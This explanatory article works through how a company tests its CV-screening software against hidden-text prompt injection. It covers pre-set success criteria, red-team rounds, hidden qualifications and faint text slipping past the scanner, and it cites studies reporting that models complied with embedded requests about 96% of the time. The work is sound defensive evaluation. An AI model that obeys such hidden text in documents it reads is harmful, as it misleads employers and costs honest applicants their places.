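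A flagged CV goes to a recruiter because the scanner can be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues checked their detector by hand, they estimated that about 14% of the CVs it flagged contained no deliberate manipulation. Typical false alarms came from decorative text and watermark fragments. Barach also recommends human review over automatic rejection, and points out that unusual formatting depends partly on the tools and templates an applicant has. The Star reports that some recruiters reject anyone who hides text, but they should at least make sure that the applicant hid it.

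### The criterion

Before any testing, the company writes down and dates its criterion:

- Success rate: fewer than 1% of attempts put someone on the shortlist who would not otherwise be there, at 95% confidence (one-sided).
- Testers: two experienced people have a full description of the measures and a copy of the software, and may use any kind of hidden text.
- Budget: they have ten working days and make at least 400 attempts, and the company fixes the exact number in advance.
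- Honest applicants: at the same settings, the measures harm fewer than 1% of honest CVs, also at 95% confidence. A CV is harmed if the software loses or misreads visible information relevant to the job, or holds up the application for more than one working day.

### Known attacks, then informed testers

An engineer first tries 299 hidden instructions from public collections. None succeeds, so the upper bound on the success rate is just under 1% by the formula for clean runs. The result meets the criterion's numerical limit but not its condition on testers, because nobody designed these attacks with knowledge of the scanner. The developers had also used the same collections to build the scanner. Barach makes a similar point about benchmarks, that a test containing only the phrases a detector was built to find measures only how well it detects those phrases.

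The two informed testers then make 400 attempts, and 14 succeed. The success rate is 3.5%, with an upper bound of about 5.4%. The measures fail, since even the observed rate is more than three times the limit. If ordinary applicants succeeded as often as the testers, seven people a year would lose a place.

Eleven of the 14 successful attacks used hidden qualifications, which the scanner misses because it searches for instructions. Real detectors have the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, two found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated ones. The third found 87%, but more than 99% of its alarms were false.

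The eleven successes that used hidden keywords should count, because the company's own goal covers all hidden text and applicants lose their places whether or not the weakness is specific to AI. The company might argue for excluding them because hidden keywords also fool hand-written rules, but the measures would still be inadequate, since the remaining 3 successes in 400 give an upper bound of about 1.9%.

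### The second measure

Improving the scanner would probably not be enough. When Barach tested defences on a simulated screening system, 16.7% of attacks still succeeded against the complete set of filters. Clearly separating the CV from the operator's instructions stopped every attack, even without filters. This is largely because Barach built the simulation never to act on text in the separated part. Barach acknowledges this and expects real models to do worse.

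Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models and found that separating and marking CV text, together with explicit rules on who may change a decision, cut compliance with embedded requests from about 96% to below 6%. This is a large improvement, but a result near 6% would still fail a criterion of 1%. The study also tested compliance with requests, so it doesn't show whether a model would believe a hidden qualification.

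*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a change to the whole system in which a separate model call reads each CV and fills in a fixed form, with fields such as years of experience. Ordinary software then ranks the forms. Hidden text in one CV can no longer affect how the model reads another, but an applicant can still use it to improve their own entry. The paper treats this as acceptable because a well-written CV could do the same. The hiring company can't accept it, because its goal is to prevent applicants from improving their entries with hidden text.

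It therefore adds a step before the form. The software turns each page into an image and reads the text from that image, so most text that a person couldn't see never reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend comparing what a machine extracts with what a person sees. Their comparison took about 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per CV. At that price, checking 20,000 applications a year would cost about $270, so expense would be a weak reason for the company to skip the step.

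Scoring CVs separately also removes variation caused by the order in which the model sees them. Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of CVs side by side, and all four chose the stronger CV much more often when it came second.

### The final test

For the next round, the company plans 500 attempts and allows one success. With 400 attempts, it couldn't have allowed any, and a system with a true success rate of 0.2% would have had only a 45% chance of passing. The new plan raises that chance to 74%.

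The testers get a description of the new design and another ten days to write new attacks. One of the 500 succeeds, using text so faint that no recruiter notices it, although the software can still read it in the image. The observed rate is 0.2% and the upper bound is about 0.95%, so the measure passes narrowly.

Reading from images could also harm honest applicants. The software misread relevant information in three of 1,000 honest CVs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the error rate. This meets the limit, but two of the three errors occurred among the 200 two-column CVs. The company should fix the problem with two-column CVs even though its criterion sets no separate limit for them.

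With the second measure in place, the protection is adequate for this goal and against testers with this knowledge and budget. This verdict doesn't cover poisoned training data or leaks of applicants' details, which need their own criteria.

### The rest of the file

An assessor needs more than the result to check this verdict:

| Document | Illustrative content | What an assessor can do with it |
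|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Dated 2 March, before the first test, with the reasons for each limit | Rule out that the company moved the limit to fit the result |
| Version record | The exact language model, image reader, scanner and settings | Give a second laboratory the same system |
| Attempt log | All 1,199 attempts in three rounds, including the failures | Recalculate the rates and repeat the successful attacks |
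| Comparison runs | The rankings of each list without hidden text, and all repeated rankings | Check which applicants would otherwise have made the shortlist |
| Honest CVs | The 1,000 CVs, with the three errors marked | Look for groups with more errors |
| Screening records | Each applicant's form, score and reasons, the rules in force and any exceptions | Compare a sample with the original CVs |
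| Remaining doubts | The faint text and the two-column errors | Decide where to test further |
| Instructions for use | Employers must have a recruiter read every shortlisted CV and must not reject flagged applicants automatically | Check whether employers use the software as tested |

The attempt log has to include the failed round, because a company that kept retesting would eventually pass by luck. An assessor who sees one failure, a major redesign and one pass has little reason to suspect this, but would have more reason if the log showed nine failures with only minor changes between them before the pass.

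The screening records can reveal manipulation that doesn't show in the shortlist. Roy and colleagues found that an attack can make a model's decision, its assessment of qualifications and its stated reasons contradict each other, sometimes without changing the decision. They also want records to distinguish evidence from permitted exceptions. If a manager waives a degree requirement, the record should show the waiver rather than a degree the applicant doesn't have.

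Employers need the instructions for use because the company's measures include a recruiter whom it doesn't employ.

### Where two assessors could still disagree

The first disagreement is about what counts as hidden. In another of the 500 attempts, small grey text put an applicant on the shortlist. The company had asked three recruiters to look at the page at normal size, and one of them saw the text, so the testers called it visible and didn't count the attempt. An assessor could reasonably reply that two of the three recruiters missed it, and that most employers have only one person read a CV. Counting the attempt makes two successes in 500, which puts the upper bound at about 1.3%, and the measure fails. The assessor has the better argument, because the goal is to protect applicants from text that recruiters overlook, but the criterion should have settled this in advance.

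The assessors could also disagree about how different the attacks were. The testers had 125 ideas and tried four versions of each. If the results for versions of the same idea have a correlation of 0.01, the 500 attempts count as about 485 independent ones, and the measure still passes. At a correlation of 0.1, they count as only about 385, and the upper bound rises above 1%. One success is too few to estimate the correlation. The 14 successes in the earlier round offer some guidance, but they came from a different design.

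Both disagreements matter because the result is close to the limit. The company could settle them with a new test of 1,000 attempts, using more varied attacks and a clear definition of hidden text. The test could allow up to four successful attacks, and a system with a true attack success rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. Until then, an authority could reasonably accept the verdict but ask for the larger test by a fixed date.

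### What would void the verdict

The file lists events that end the verdict or part of it, whether or not the Act also requires a new conformity assessment:

- The company changes the language model, the image reader or their settings. Both the attack test and the test on honest CVs then have to be repeated.
- The software accepts new file types or opens links in a CV. Hidden text could then arrive by a route that nobody tested.
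- An employer changes the length of the shortlist or stops having recruiters read it. The first change moves the cut-off that the test was built around, and the second removes one of the measures.
- Someone finds hidden text that works repeatedly, which other applicants could copy.
- Hidden text becomes much more common. If the share rose to the 10% that ManpowerGroup reports, the test results would still hold, but a success rate of 1% would cost 20 people a year a place instead of two, so the company would have to justify its threshold again.
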